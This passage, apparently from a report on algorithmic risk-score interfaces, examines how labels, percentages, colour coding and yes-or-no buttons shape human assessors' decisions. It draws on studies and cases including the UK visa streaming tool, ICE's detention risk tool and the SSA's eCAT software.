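The participants changed 45% of their estimates. For the four offenders with lower scores, the average estimates moved only part of the way towards the tool's figure. Even the largest change, in the second drug case, left the average 24 points above the rearrest rate. Participants answered in steps of ten percentage points, so some smaller changes of mind would not have shown up. Still, the professionals clearly did not just adopt the exact figure they were shown. Ruback and colleagues suggest that some saw the offender as an exception to the general pattern, or thought the score added nothing because the summary already contained the facts behind it.

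The amount of detail had no detectable effect on the estimates. Estimates differed between the table and the graph only for the burglaries. People who saw the graph gave higher estimates for one burglar and lower estimates for the other, so the difference may well be chance. With about 33 people per format, the study could also have missed a real effect. The participants clearly wanted the points for all eight factors and preferred the graph to the table.

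The experiment cannot show whether the score changed any sentences, because every participant saw it before choosing one. Ruback and colleagues compared the participants' choices with the actual sentences. The courts had imprisoned all six offenders, but between 28% and 78% of participants, depending on the case, would have done so. The researchers conclude that risk information does not necessarily make sentences harsher. But participants worked from a one-page summary and most were not judges, so they might have been more lenient than the courts even without a score.

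### Labels compared with percentages

The most direct test is to give one group the label and another the percentage for the same case. *A Balancing Act*, an unpublished student draft by Echeverry, did this with mock screens modelled on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child abuse. The 225 online participants all read the same ambiguous case, with a score of 57.5 out of 100. They saw the score either on a speedometer-style gauge or in an icon array, a grid of small symbols, some of them coloured in. Each graphic came with either a text label or a percentage.

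The four groups classified the case almost identically, with averages of 2.3 or 2.4 on a scale where 2 meant medium risk and 3 high risk. Participants who saw a percentage considered the tool slightly more useful, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.8 or 3.9. Of several ratings, only this one showed a statistically significant difference, so it may be a chance result. Echeverry also warns that participants, who received a $5 gift card, might have lied about their background in social work to qualify. The experiment used only one case, near the middle of the scale, so it could not show whether labels obscure the difference between a risk of 21% and one of 60%.

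One participant explained a high-risk rating for a score of 57.5 by saying, "It's more than half". That seems a natural reading, but whether it makes sense depends on how common the outcome is. In a group where 5% of children come to harm, a 20% risk is four times the average, although it is far less than half.

Other research also suggests that numbers are harder to use than they look. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises a study of potential jurors who read results from a tool that estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. They seemed more receptive to categories than to statistical explanations, and either ignored or misunderstood risk ratios, which express a person's risk as a multiple of the typical risk. Jurors are lay people who see such a report once, so the study is weaker evidence about assessors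 who use the same scale every week.

The same risk can lead to different decisions when it is worded in two equally correct ways. Monahan, Heilbrun and Silver (2002), in *Communicating Violence Risk*, report an earlier finding that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading that "20 out of 100" such patients would be violent than after reading "20% likely". The suggested reason is that 20 people are easier to picture than a probability. Ruback and colleagues cite another experiment in which "26 percent likely to be violent" led to more decisions to commit someone to an institution than "74 percent likely to be nonviolent". A designer who replaces a label with a number still has to choose between such wordings.

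A good graph might help people who struggle with numbers. In *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication*, Hilton, Frank and colleagues (2017) showed each of 442 students one of four graphs and asked how much security two offenders, one risk category apart, needed. Among the less numerate students, those shown a bar graph of probabilities recommended the most extra security for the higher-risk offender. The Pennsylvania professionals, by contrast, made similar estimates from a bar graph and a table.

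### When another model would give another score

A single score also does not show that an equally good model might have produced a different one. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this matters at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw one score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. They saw no measure of uncertainty, despite the paper's title.

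The researchers trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If the officers relied heavily on the scores, applicants should have been admitted more often when the higher of their two scores was shown.

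Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, those whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often. If the choice of score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point, but the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. In 45% of these cases the scores were only one step apart, which is a weak test of how much officers cared about the number.

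Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers largely ignored the scores or gave them weight while disregarding small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led to automatic rejection. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. Like the child-protection teams, they were well placed to resist the score's influence.

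The scores had no labels either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a one-step difference would matter if it changed the label from "moderate" to "high". Crossing a cut-off usually made no clear difference for the child-protection teams in the western county.

### Whether to show bands

According to *The case against categorical risk estimates*, judges and practitioners prefer risk bands, and the most commonly used forensic instruments require them. But in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, an interview study about a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm, 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages and criticised labels as misleading. The clinicians also wanted more guidance on what the percentages meant, and such guidance tends to reintroduce cut-offs.

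Bands may save time, since reading "high" is quicker than working out what to do about 21%, but none of the experiments above measured whether they do. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* grants that bands may have practical advantages but warns that they hide differences in risk and make predictions less precise.

Bands might also make an office more consistent if they are tied to a rule. If every "high" file must go to a second reader, two assessors will treat the same file the same way even if they disagree about what "high" means. Without a rule, people can interpret the same word very differently, as the judges and probation officers who read about Michael did.

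One remedy is to agree on what the risk labels mean. The Council of State Governments' Justice Center in the United States has developed a five-level system intended to give criminal justice agencies a common language for risk. Hogan (2020) reviews it in *Critical considerations in the development and interpretation of common risk language*. Shared definitions would narrow the range of interpretations, but different tools could still rate the same person differently. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* notes that, in the little research available, similar tools for assessing the risk of sexual offending do not necessarily put the same person in corresponding categories.

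Perhaps the best argument for bands is that people create their own when they get only a number. *How do women at increased breast cancer risk perceive and decide*, a review of interview studies, found that most women described their risk with labels such as "high risk", and some assigned themselves to these categories spontaneously. These women were patients thinking about their own health, but the Douglas County caseworker who called a score of 12 neutral did something similar. If assessors do this anyway, removing the bands might leave each of them using their own cut-offs, which nobody else can inspect.

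An official band can also mislead if the law sets its own threshold. In Washington state, the test for confining someone after a sentence for a sexual offence is whether another offence is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. A tool might label everyone above 30% "high risk". A court that saw only the label could think a person with a 35% risk met the test, while the percentage would show that he was well below the threshold.

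One compromise is to show the percentage, label and cutoff together, for example "21%: high (20% or more)". The assessor can then see that the claim is just over the cutoff and what the office means by "high". But the Colorado teams mostly ignored the percentage on their screens, so showing it beside the band may change little unless the office also trains its assessors to use it or has a rule that refers to it.

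## Colour-coded scores

Designers who sort scores into risk bands often give each band a colour, usually green, amber or red. The benefits office could print the word "high" in black on its 100 flagged claims, or put a red bar across the top of each file. Both designs mark the same claims, but the red bar might lead to more refusals, because colour can draw an assessor's eye to a file, show him which band it falls in, and suggest that the claimant is dangerous or guilty.

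An office may not want all of these effects. An office with a long queue has good reason to make some files stand out, but no reason to make the claimants look dishonest. An assessor who takes the red bar to mean "this claim is wrong" is mistaken about 75 of the 100 claims. If he takes it to mean "this person is cheating", he is probably mistaken even more often, because some of the 25 wrong claims are likely to be honest slips, such as a misplaced comma.

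### How to tell the effects apart

To test whether colour draws attention, a researcher could put a bright blue mark on randomly chosen claims and tell the assessors that it means nothing. If they still opened the marked claims sooner or read them for longer, the brightness alone would explain it. The extra attention could lead to more refusals even if assessors judged every claim by the same standard, because an assessor who spends ten minutes on a file may find errors that he would miss in two.

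To test whether colour matters as a band marker, researchers need to move the cut-off. Every assessor would see the percentage, on a blue background below the cut-off and an equally strong purple one above it. The cut-off would be 20% for half of the assessors and 30% for the other half. A claim with a 25% risk would be purple for the first group and blue for the second, so any difference in how often they refused it would come from the band. A further group could see "low" and "high" in black, which would show whether colour adds anything to the word.

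To test whether red suggests danger or guilt, a researcher would compare it with an equally strong blue, keeping the claims, cut-off and wording the same. The researcher would ask assessors how likely the claim is to be wrong and, separately, how likely the claimant is to have lied. If red raised only the second estimate, it would be making people look guilty without making their claims look riskier. The researcher would also need to check that assessors spent equally long on the red and blue files, since red might simply attract more attention.

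### Coloured cells in risk matrices

A risk matrix is a coloured grid with the likelihood of an event along one side and the harm it would do along the other. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, organisations generally treat hazards in green cells as acceptable, those in red cells as intolerable, and those in yellow cells as needing more work to reduce the risk. Organisations often state these as strict rules, although the preferred practice is to use the colours as a guide to the decision.

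Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet about their research, that colour biased people towards moves that took a risk into a cell of a different colour. Suppose a hospital can afford one safety measure. The first would cut patients' chance of a fall from 25% to 15%, which moves falls from a red cell to an amber one. The second would cut the chance of an equally harmful infection from 60% to 40%, but infections would stay red. The first measure would spare 10 out of 100 patients and the second would spare 20, but someone with this bias would be drawn to the first.

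The leaflet does not give the number of participants in the colour studies or the size of the bias, so it is evidence that the bias exists but not that it is large. The task also differs from that of an assessor, who usually judges a risk and has no means of reducing it. The bias would be more relevant to a manager who decides where to send extra staff and wants fewer red files on the monthly report.

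People who were good with numbers were the most likely to show the bias, so training in statistics may not protect assessors. The opposite pattern appeared in *Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor*, in which 103 people with diabetes considered blood glucose readings shown with and without colour. At the lowest level of numeracy, 18 out of 31 said they would act on high readings shown in colour and 13 out of 31 on high readings without it. At the highest level, colour made no difference. The gap of five people could easily be chance, but the two findings may also be compatible. Colour on a glucose meter helps patients who do not know which readings are high. In a matrix, people who are comfortable with numbers might give the boundaries extra weight because they assume that someone had a good reason for putting them there.

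### Whether red by itself changes judgements

Psychologists have also tested red where it carries no information. In *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*, 142 people played an online game in which they inflated red and blue balloons that were equally likely to burst. On average, they burst 5.7 red balloons and 6.1 blue ones, which suggests that they were slightly more careful with red. The researchers tested only for a difference in that direction, and a test for a difference in either direction would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

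Results from other tasks are mixed. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 scoping review, covers a well-known line of research in which people briefly see red before a test of ability. In one experiment, participants solved fewer anagrams after seeing red than after seeing green. But of the 50 results the review recorded for this group of studies, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed. None of the 27 results in a related group showed an effect.

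People also differ in what they associate with red. *Red and Risk Preferences* (2021) reports three studies in the United States and China, in which the effect of red compared with green on people's appetite for risk depended on their culture and personal associations. Americans tend to associate green with gain, while Chinese people tend to associate red with gain. In an office with staff from several countries, a red bar may therefore not mean the same thing to everyone, at least until they have learned the office's colour code.

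These experiments count against the idea that red automatically makes people cautious or harsh. They are less informative about risk scores, because a red score is meant to convey information. The assessor knows that the office uses red for its highest band, so he has reason to take it seriously. The Dutch data protection authority was concerned that he would take it to mean fraud, and a balloon game cannot test whether that happens.

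### What patients read into a colour

Interviews about cancer risk show how people combine a colour with a number. For *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* (2017), Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues interviewed 27 members of the public in Cambridge about their risk of developing cancer within ten years. Participants saw the percentage first on a grey thermometer and then on one coloured from green to red. Almost all of them thought the percentage was low when they saw it on the grey thermometer.

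Most participants preferred the coloured versions, and many interpreted the number mainly by its colour. One woman was relieved to see her risk in the green part and said, "I didn't even need to look at that percentage." Two participants disliked the colour. One called it childish and pointed out that a low number in red would be confusing. The other felt that the researchers were trying to manipulate how people interpreted the risk, and became sceptical of the risk itself. Only one of the 27 participants reacted this way, but the reaction matters for offices too, because an assessor who thinks a display is meant to sway him might discount a sound score.

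Colour can also correct a misunderstanding. For *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, Hill, Spink and colleagues (2010) held focus groups with 19 members of the public and 18 general practitioners in Australia. They used the example of a woman with a 16% chance of a heart attack or stroke within five years, which Australian guidance counted as high. Most of the lay participants thought 16% on its own was safe because it was far below 75% or 80%. They became concerned when they saw it in the red part of a thermometer or next to the average risk for someone of the same age.

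Green caused the opposite mistake. Some displays showed the risk as a crowd of faces, most of them green and smiling and a few red and sad. Some people saw mostly green and concluded that they were safe. "I'm not thinking I'm one of the red people, I think I'm the green," one participant said. Assessors could make the same mistake if the benefits office coloured unflagged claims green. Those claims include 25 wrong ones, as many as there are under the red bar.

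None of these people were assessors. The patients and members of the public were thinking about their own health, and the general practitioners were describing how they expected patients to react. Usher-Smith and colleagues also found that people's ideas of a high cancer risk ranged from 0.5% to 60%. Someone seeing a risk figure for the first time needs help judging it, which colour provides. An assessor who has handled hundreds of scores may need less help, but might still rely on the colour under time pressure because it is quicker to read.

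The displays also serve different purposes. The general practitioners wanted pictures to motivate patients to change their habits, so a frightening red could be an advantage. A benefits office is supposed to decide each claim on its merits. Sutherland and Protopopescu draw the same distinction when they advise against colour in risk matrices meant to inform rather than persuade.

### The UK visa streaming tool

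The best-documented case of colour-coded files in a public office comes from the UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. From 2015 to 2020 it used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). An officer then decided whether to grant the visa. David Bolt, then the independent inspector of the immigration system, examined the tool twice. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) covered two of the offices that used it, and *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) covered a later version.

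At the first inspection, the tool worked through yes-or-no questions. By the second, it added up points for factors including the applicant's nationality, age, occupation and travel history, and records of immigration abuse by similar applicants. The Home Office described red applications as appearing to have "a greater likelihood of refusal". An officer who knew this definition could take red as a forecast of his own decision as well as a measure of risk.

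Amber and red applications required extra checks, such as verifying documents, telephoning employers or interviewing the applicant's sponsor in the UK. Officers' daily targets also depended on the colour. The table shows the targets for visit visas in Croydon and what happened to the applications in January and February 2017. The minutes per file assume a seven-hour day.

| Colour | Target per day | Minutes per file | Applications | Approved |
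|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 96% |
| Amber | 35 | 12 | 3,662 | 81% |
| Red | 25 | 17 | 6,421 | 49% |

Officers approved almost half of red applications. In 2019, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after satisfying himself about the applicants' jobs, income and reasons for travelling. For settlement visas, which allow people to move to the UK, Croydon approved a larger share of red applications (72.2%) than amber ones (62.5%). Bolt does not report the number of applications, and these percentages could represent as few as 13 approvals out of 18 red applications and five out of eight amber ones, so the higher rate for red applications may be due to chance.

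Bolt was more concerned about the green files. He warned in 2017 of confirmation bias, in which an officer looks for evidence that fits the colour and neglects evidence against it. The paperwork is better evidence of this than the 96% approval rate, which could also result from an accurate tool putting mostly sound applications in green. In 13 of the Croydon approvals that inspectors sampled, the officer had justified the decision with a standard text that included "Streamed Green" and contained nothing specific to the applicant. Internal guidance also told officers not to keep copies of documents for approved green files, so a manager who later wanted to check such a decision would have had little evidence to review.

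A higher-risk colour did not guarantee a more careful review. The note on one amber application recorded extra checks by an officer, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had done them. Managers appeared to use the colour to defend other decisions that inspectors disputed, although the same managers had described it as only an indicator.

The Home Office strongly rejected the suggestion that the tool was becoming the real decision-maker. It told inspectors that the colour was "an indicative risk rating" and that officers still assessed credibility and evidence. But its internal guidance was inconsistent. One passage warned against setting expected approval rates for each colour because this could cause unconscious bias, while another said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued". In all four offices that Bolt's team visited for the second report, some staff worried about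 over-reliance on the tool. Some officers said it was "dumbing down" their work.

The Home Office checked the tool in a way that may have made such over-reliance hard to detect. In September 2018, an internal review found that officers had approved 65% of red and 88% of amber applications from India, and concluded that the criteria for streaming "could be tighter". In effect, the reviewers judged the colours by how well they matched the officers' decisions. If officers had refused more red applications because they were red, the colours would have looked more accurate. Because Home Office guidance listed approval rates and previous refusals among the factors used in streaming, the extra refusals could also have helped to keep similar applicants in the red band.

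### Why the tool ended

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with support from Foxglove, which campaigns on the use of technology. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the charity argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented the charity, set out the complaint in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*. It said that applicants with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, and that officials then examined their applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them. This is one side's account, but Bolt had also listed nationality among the scored factors.

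Before any court had ruled, the government agreed in a letter of 3 August to stop using the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process. SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm*, citing the charity's statement, reports that the redesign was to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the Home Office did not accept the allegations. The case therefore did not establish that the tool was unlawful, let alone that an office may not colour-code its files. The complaint was mainly about which applicants were rated red, and it would have applied equally to a tool that printed "high risk" in black.

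### Why the approval rates cannot isolate colour

Colour may explain little of the gap between 96% and 49%, because the gap could have been similar if the officers had never seen a colour. Red applications may have been weaker on average. Some officers might also have been harder on certain nationalities without any tool, and since nationality contributed to the rating, those applicants would have been overrepresented among the red files. An officer with 17 minutes and a list of extra checks will also find more reasons to refuse than one with six minutes and no extra checks.

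The colour also influenced who decided an application and how easily they could approve or refuse it. In Sheffield, junior staff handled the green and amber student applications, while more senior staff took the red ones. By the second inspection, an officer needed a manager's agreement to approve a red application, or to refuse a green one if no further checks or adverse information had come up. Any of these rules could change the approval rate even if the screen showed no colours.

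The Home Office could have tested the effect of the colour by hiding the colour from a random half of its officers while keeping the same checks, targets and sign-off rules. But an officer given 17 minutes for a file would have guessed that it was red, so every file in the test would have needed the same amount of time.

Very little direct evidence exists on how colour affects assessors who decide about real people. The closest comes from the western US county, where child-protection teams screened in more reports at the point where the display turned from orange to red. The risk band changed at the same point, so its label could explain the increase instead. The experiments that varied colour separately involved patients or online volunteers rather than professionals deciding cases.

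### Urgent files and colour-blind assessors

The practical case for colour is that assessors see urgent files sooner, because a red line is easy to spot in a long list. Bolt thought it sensible to divide visa applications into groups, given how many there were. In child protection, where a delay of a day can matter, seeing urgent files sooner could outweigh some bias in the decisions that follow.

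But the colour has to represent urgency, and a risk score often measures something else. In the benefits office, the red bar marks claims that are likely to be wrong, so a woman who will lose her home on Friday may have an ordinary claim with no flag. For visa applicants, red could even mean a longer wait, since the extra checks took time. An office can also put urgent files at the top of the list without colouring them. If it does colour the list, it does not have to repeat the colour inside the file, where the assessor has already started reading and the colour would mainly affect what he thinks of the claimant.

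People with the most common forms of colour blindness also find red and green hard to tell apart. Participants in Hill and colleagues' focus groups raised this problem with displays for patients. An assessor with colour blindness could overlook a flag that a colleague without it would notice immediately. If a word or number appeared beside the colour, both could see which band the file is in, but the red would still stand out more to the colleague.

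Shades of a single colour avoid part of the problem, because people who confuse red and green can still tell light from dark. Wood, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Requirements for a Postoperative Pediatric Pain Risk Communication Tool*, held focus groups with ten clinicians and nine family members about a display of children's risk of pain after surgery. They concluded that it should use shades of blue, which would be less threatening and work for colour-blind users. In the benefits office, dark blue would probably suggest fraud less strongly than red, but a dark file would still stand out in a list of pale ones.

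## Yes-or-no choices

Suppose a benefits claimant who pays €650 a month in rent misplaces a comma and enters €6,500. The tool flags her claim, but the assessor immediately sees that it is a typing error.

Before the office introduced the tool, he could respond to such a claim by phoning her, putting it aside until she sent a copy of the lease, paying the part that was clearly due, paying it and warning her to check the next form more carefully, or refusing it. The new screen only lets him approve the claim or refuse it, by choosing "yes" or "no".

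If the benefit covers 40% of the rent, she should receive €260 a month. The assessor can answer "yes", which pays her €2,600 (€2,340 too much), or "no", which pays her nothing (€260 too little). If he wants to keep the payment error small, he will refuse her even though he knows she is entitled to money. Automation bias doesn't explain this refusal, because he understands the claim.

The office would also struggle to find the mistake later, because its records show that the tool flagged the claim and the assessor refused it, as if both had been right. Of the office's 100 flagged claims, 25 are wrong as they stand. If ten of those are wrong only because of harmless slips, an assessor who judges every file correctly will still turn away ten people who qualify for a payment, and all 25 refusals will look sound in the records.

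Assessors can sometimes work around the screen, such as by refusing the claim and phoning the claimant to tell her to apply again. That costs her weeks of rent money, and the assessor has to know what he is allowed to do. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown him how to change it.

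### Stating a risk or naming an action

A screen can also narrow a decision by recommending an action instead of only stating a risk. To turn a risk into an action, someone has to judge how bad it is to refuse an honest claimant compared with paying a wrong claim. The assessor makes that judgement if the screen shows only the risk, but if it shows a recommendation, the designer has already made it, and the assessor may not know how.

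The philosophy paper *Owning Decisions* draws this distinction and argues that a system can't recommend an action without presupposing value judgements. It adds that purely descriptive output isn't neutral either. For instance, the child-protection scores quantify the risk but not the harm of intervening.

The options an interface offers affect how an assessor interprets a risk rating. If "high risk" appears above two buttons marked "approve" and "refuse", the assessor can easily take it as a recommendation to refuse. If there is also a button marked "phone the claimant", the assessor might do that instead.

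### The same advice as an instruction and as a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people follow an instruction more readily than a description of risk. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

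The summaries described the man as white or Black, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. For each emergency, the researchers assigned these details at random. One group of participants received no advice. The other four received advice from a biased or unbiased language model, either as an instruction ("you should call for police help") or as a flag that the call showed a risk of violence. The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was Black or Muslim. The researchers had produced this bias by training an existing model, GPT-2, on just 2,000 short example sentences.

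The table shows how a man's identity affected the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means his identity made no difference. If participants called the police on 30% of white men, a value of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of Black men in the same situation.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
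| Clinicians, Black compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black compared with white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four values for the biased instruction differ from 1 by more than chance would readily explain. Participants who showed no detectable bias on their own therefore made biased decisions when they received biased instructions from the model, and clinicians did so about as much as non-experts. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep to their own, unbiased judgement.

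The evidence that the wording changed how far people followed the model is stronger than the evidence that it removed the racial disparity. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased model instructed them to call as when it did not. The corresponding ratio for the biased flag was 0.87, and the two margins of error do not overlap. The margins of error for the disparity between Black and white men do overlap. Among clinicians, the data are compatible with a disparity as low as 1.06 for the instruction and as high as 1.65 for the flag.

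Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling them by 2.74, while its flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Non-experts barely responded to the flag. Flags may protect people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice. Whether this improves decisions depends on how often the advice is right, which this experiment could not show. The unbiased model treated the groups equally, but it did not necessarily identify the men who would have become violent.

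Part of the difference might come from when the messages appeared, as well as how they were worded. Participants who received instructions saw one on every call, because the model recommended medical help whenever it did not recommend the police. In the flag groups, calls that the model considered safe had no flag. The explicit recommendations of medical help could have widened the gap between those calls and the ones where the model recommended the police.

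The participants also decided about invented callers in an online survey. Staff on a real hotline could ask another question first, but participants had to pick one of two answers. With only two options, a flag for violence pointed fairly clearly towards the police, because participants knew they should call them if they expected violence. Yet they followed the flag much less than the instruction to call the police.

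### A recommendation removed from an immigration tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain the people it arrests while their deportation cases are pending. The law requires detention for some of them. ICE can detain the rest, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on other conditions.

Since 2013, ICE officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide whether to detain someone. It combines government records with interview answers, rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, and makes a recommendation. The officer agrees or disagrees, and must give reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor then makes the final decision. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how ICE reduced the number of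 possible recommendations in two steps.

| Version in use | What the tool could recommend | What ICE staff could decide where detention was not mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2013 | Release, bond, detention without bond, referral to a supervisor | Release, bond, detention without bond |
| From February 2015 | Release, detention without bond, referral to a supervisor | Release, bond, detention without bond |
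| From June 2017 | Detention without bond, referral to a supervisor | Release, bond, detention without bond |

The government has confirmed the 2017 change. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes a statement by the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, that it removed the "release" recommendation to align the process with an executive order by President Trump. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report in which an ICE spokesman said the same and added that staff could overrule the tool. The ABA Journal headline slightly overstates the change, because the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor.

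In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) tested whether the change affected officers' decisions. He looked for an abrupt shift on 5 June 2017, when the new version came into use, because a gradual trend would not produce one. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Before the change, officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. After the change, the tool recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing, and officers mostly followed it. They overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

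This does not prove that removing "release" from the list of recommendations halved the releases, because on the same day ICE also changed how the tool scored the risk of absconding and made it refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation. He also suggests that ICE officers may have followed the tool so closely because they lack independence. Judges who set bail, by contrast, have overridden more than half of the recommendations to detain in some places. An officer who answers to a supervisor might reasonably take the removal of "release" as a sign of what his managers want.

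Staff in New York were already detaining more people before the software changed. In February 2017, the new administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans found that overrides for people whom the tool rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June because the tool no longer recommended the releases that staff had been rejecting. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE used override rates to judge how well the tool worked, a measure that improved when ICE changed the tool to agree with its staff.

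An even sharper change followed the removal of the bond recommendation two years earlier. Among people whom the New York office detained, staff set a bond for 559 in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, though the law still allowed bonds. ICE had also changed its enforcement priorities and its scoring, so the missing recommendation may not be the only cause. Still, it seems unlikely that a different mix of cases left only one person out of 1,525 suitable for a bond.

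The New York figures came before a federal court in 2020, when detainees alleged that the office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein recounts the changes to the tool as the plaintiffs' allegations and summarises an analysis that Hausman did for them. It found that, among people whom the tool rated low on both risks, the office released or set a bond for 409 of 874 before the June 2017 change, but only 12 of 322 afterwards.

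ICE denied that such a policy existed. A senior official said officers still considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. Those criminal histories might explain a high overall detention rate, but they are a weaker explanation for detaining people whom ICE's own tool rated low risk. Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the case is decided. In a motion that December, published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the plaintiffs said ICE was still using the tool as modified in June 2017.

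Officers kept some power to release people. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a 2024 audit by the department's inspector general. Over two fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, or about 3%. The auditors had the opposite concern from the detainees, that ICE was releasing dangerous people. They found that staff had not sufficiently justified the release in 190 of the 266 cases they sampled.

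### A line of reasoning blocked by software

Software can allow any final decision but still restrict the reasons for it. The US Social Security Administration requires the staff who make first decisions on disability claims to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through a five-step legal test in a fixed order and turns their answers into a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

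In the opinion article *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) describes how version 9.0 of eCAT stopped staff from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency made this change in the program's settings and left the underlying regulation as it was. Talbert argues that such a block can work like a new legal rule that the public never had a chance to comment on. A court may not notice the block, because reasoning that the program does not allow will not appear in the explanation.

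The word "inadvertently" suggests a more favourable reading. If staff had been mistakenly using the rule in claims it could not lawfully decide, blocking it in software would have protected claimants from an error more reliably than a memo. Whether the change was a correction or a hidden policy depends on whether the blocked use was ever legally correct. Talbert gives no example of a claimant who lost because of the change, so the case is better evidence that an agency can restrict reasoning through software than that the restriction harmed anyone.

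The benefits office could create the same problem with a list of reasons for refusal. If the list contains "rent too high" but not "probable typing error", the assessor has to choose "rent too high" for the woman with the misplaced comma. A judge who later reads the file will see that her rent was too high and have no reason to think the assessor suspected a typing error.

### Why an office might want only two answers

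An assessor can handle more files if he only has to choose between two buttons. Limiting the answers can also make treatment more equal, because an assessor who is free to phone claimants may phone those who sound like him and refuse the rest. Managers can also count yeses and noes and compare assessors much more easily than if the outcomes were scattered through hundreds of written notes.

But two assessors can be consistent and both wrong, as when both refuse the claim with the misplaced comma. The time they save may be lost if the claimant appeals. If a phone call takes ten minutes and an appeal takes two hours of staff time, the office saves time by calling if more than one call in twelve prevents an appeal. Auditors can easily count "detain" and "release" decisions, but the inspector general found that most of the sampled files did not adequately explain why ICE had released someone.

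### Adding "need more information"

A third button marked "need more information" would let the assessor phone the woman and confirm that her rent is €650. But unless he can also correct the figure, he still has to overpay her or refuse. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests in its draft that an interface could let assessors check, correct and add data as well as request it. For harmless mistakes, a "correct and pay" option is more important than a "need more information" button.

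The extra button would slow the work somewhat. If each call takes ten minutes, the assessor spends three hours and 20 minutes on the phone when he queries 20 of the 100 flagged claims, and almost 17 hours when he queries them all. Assessors might well overuse the button, since postponing a hard case is more comfortable than deciding it. The office could limit this by requiring them to state which fact is missing and how it could change the decision. They could ask whether the rent is €650 or €6,500, for example, but not just write "claim looks odd".

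That requirement would also make the third answer easy to audit, because the office could count how often a query changed the payment. An interface with only two buttons wouldn't provide that count. If queries to claimants with foreign surnames almost never changed the payment, the office might be delaying those claims for no good reason.

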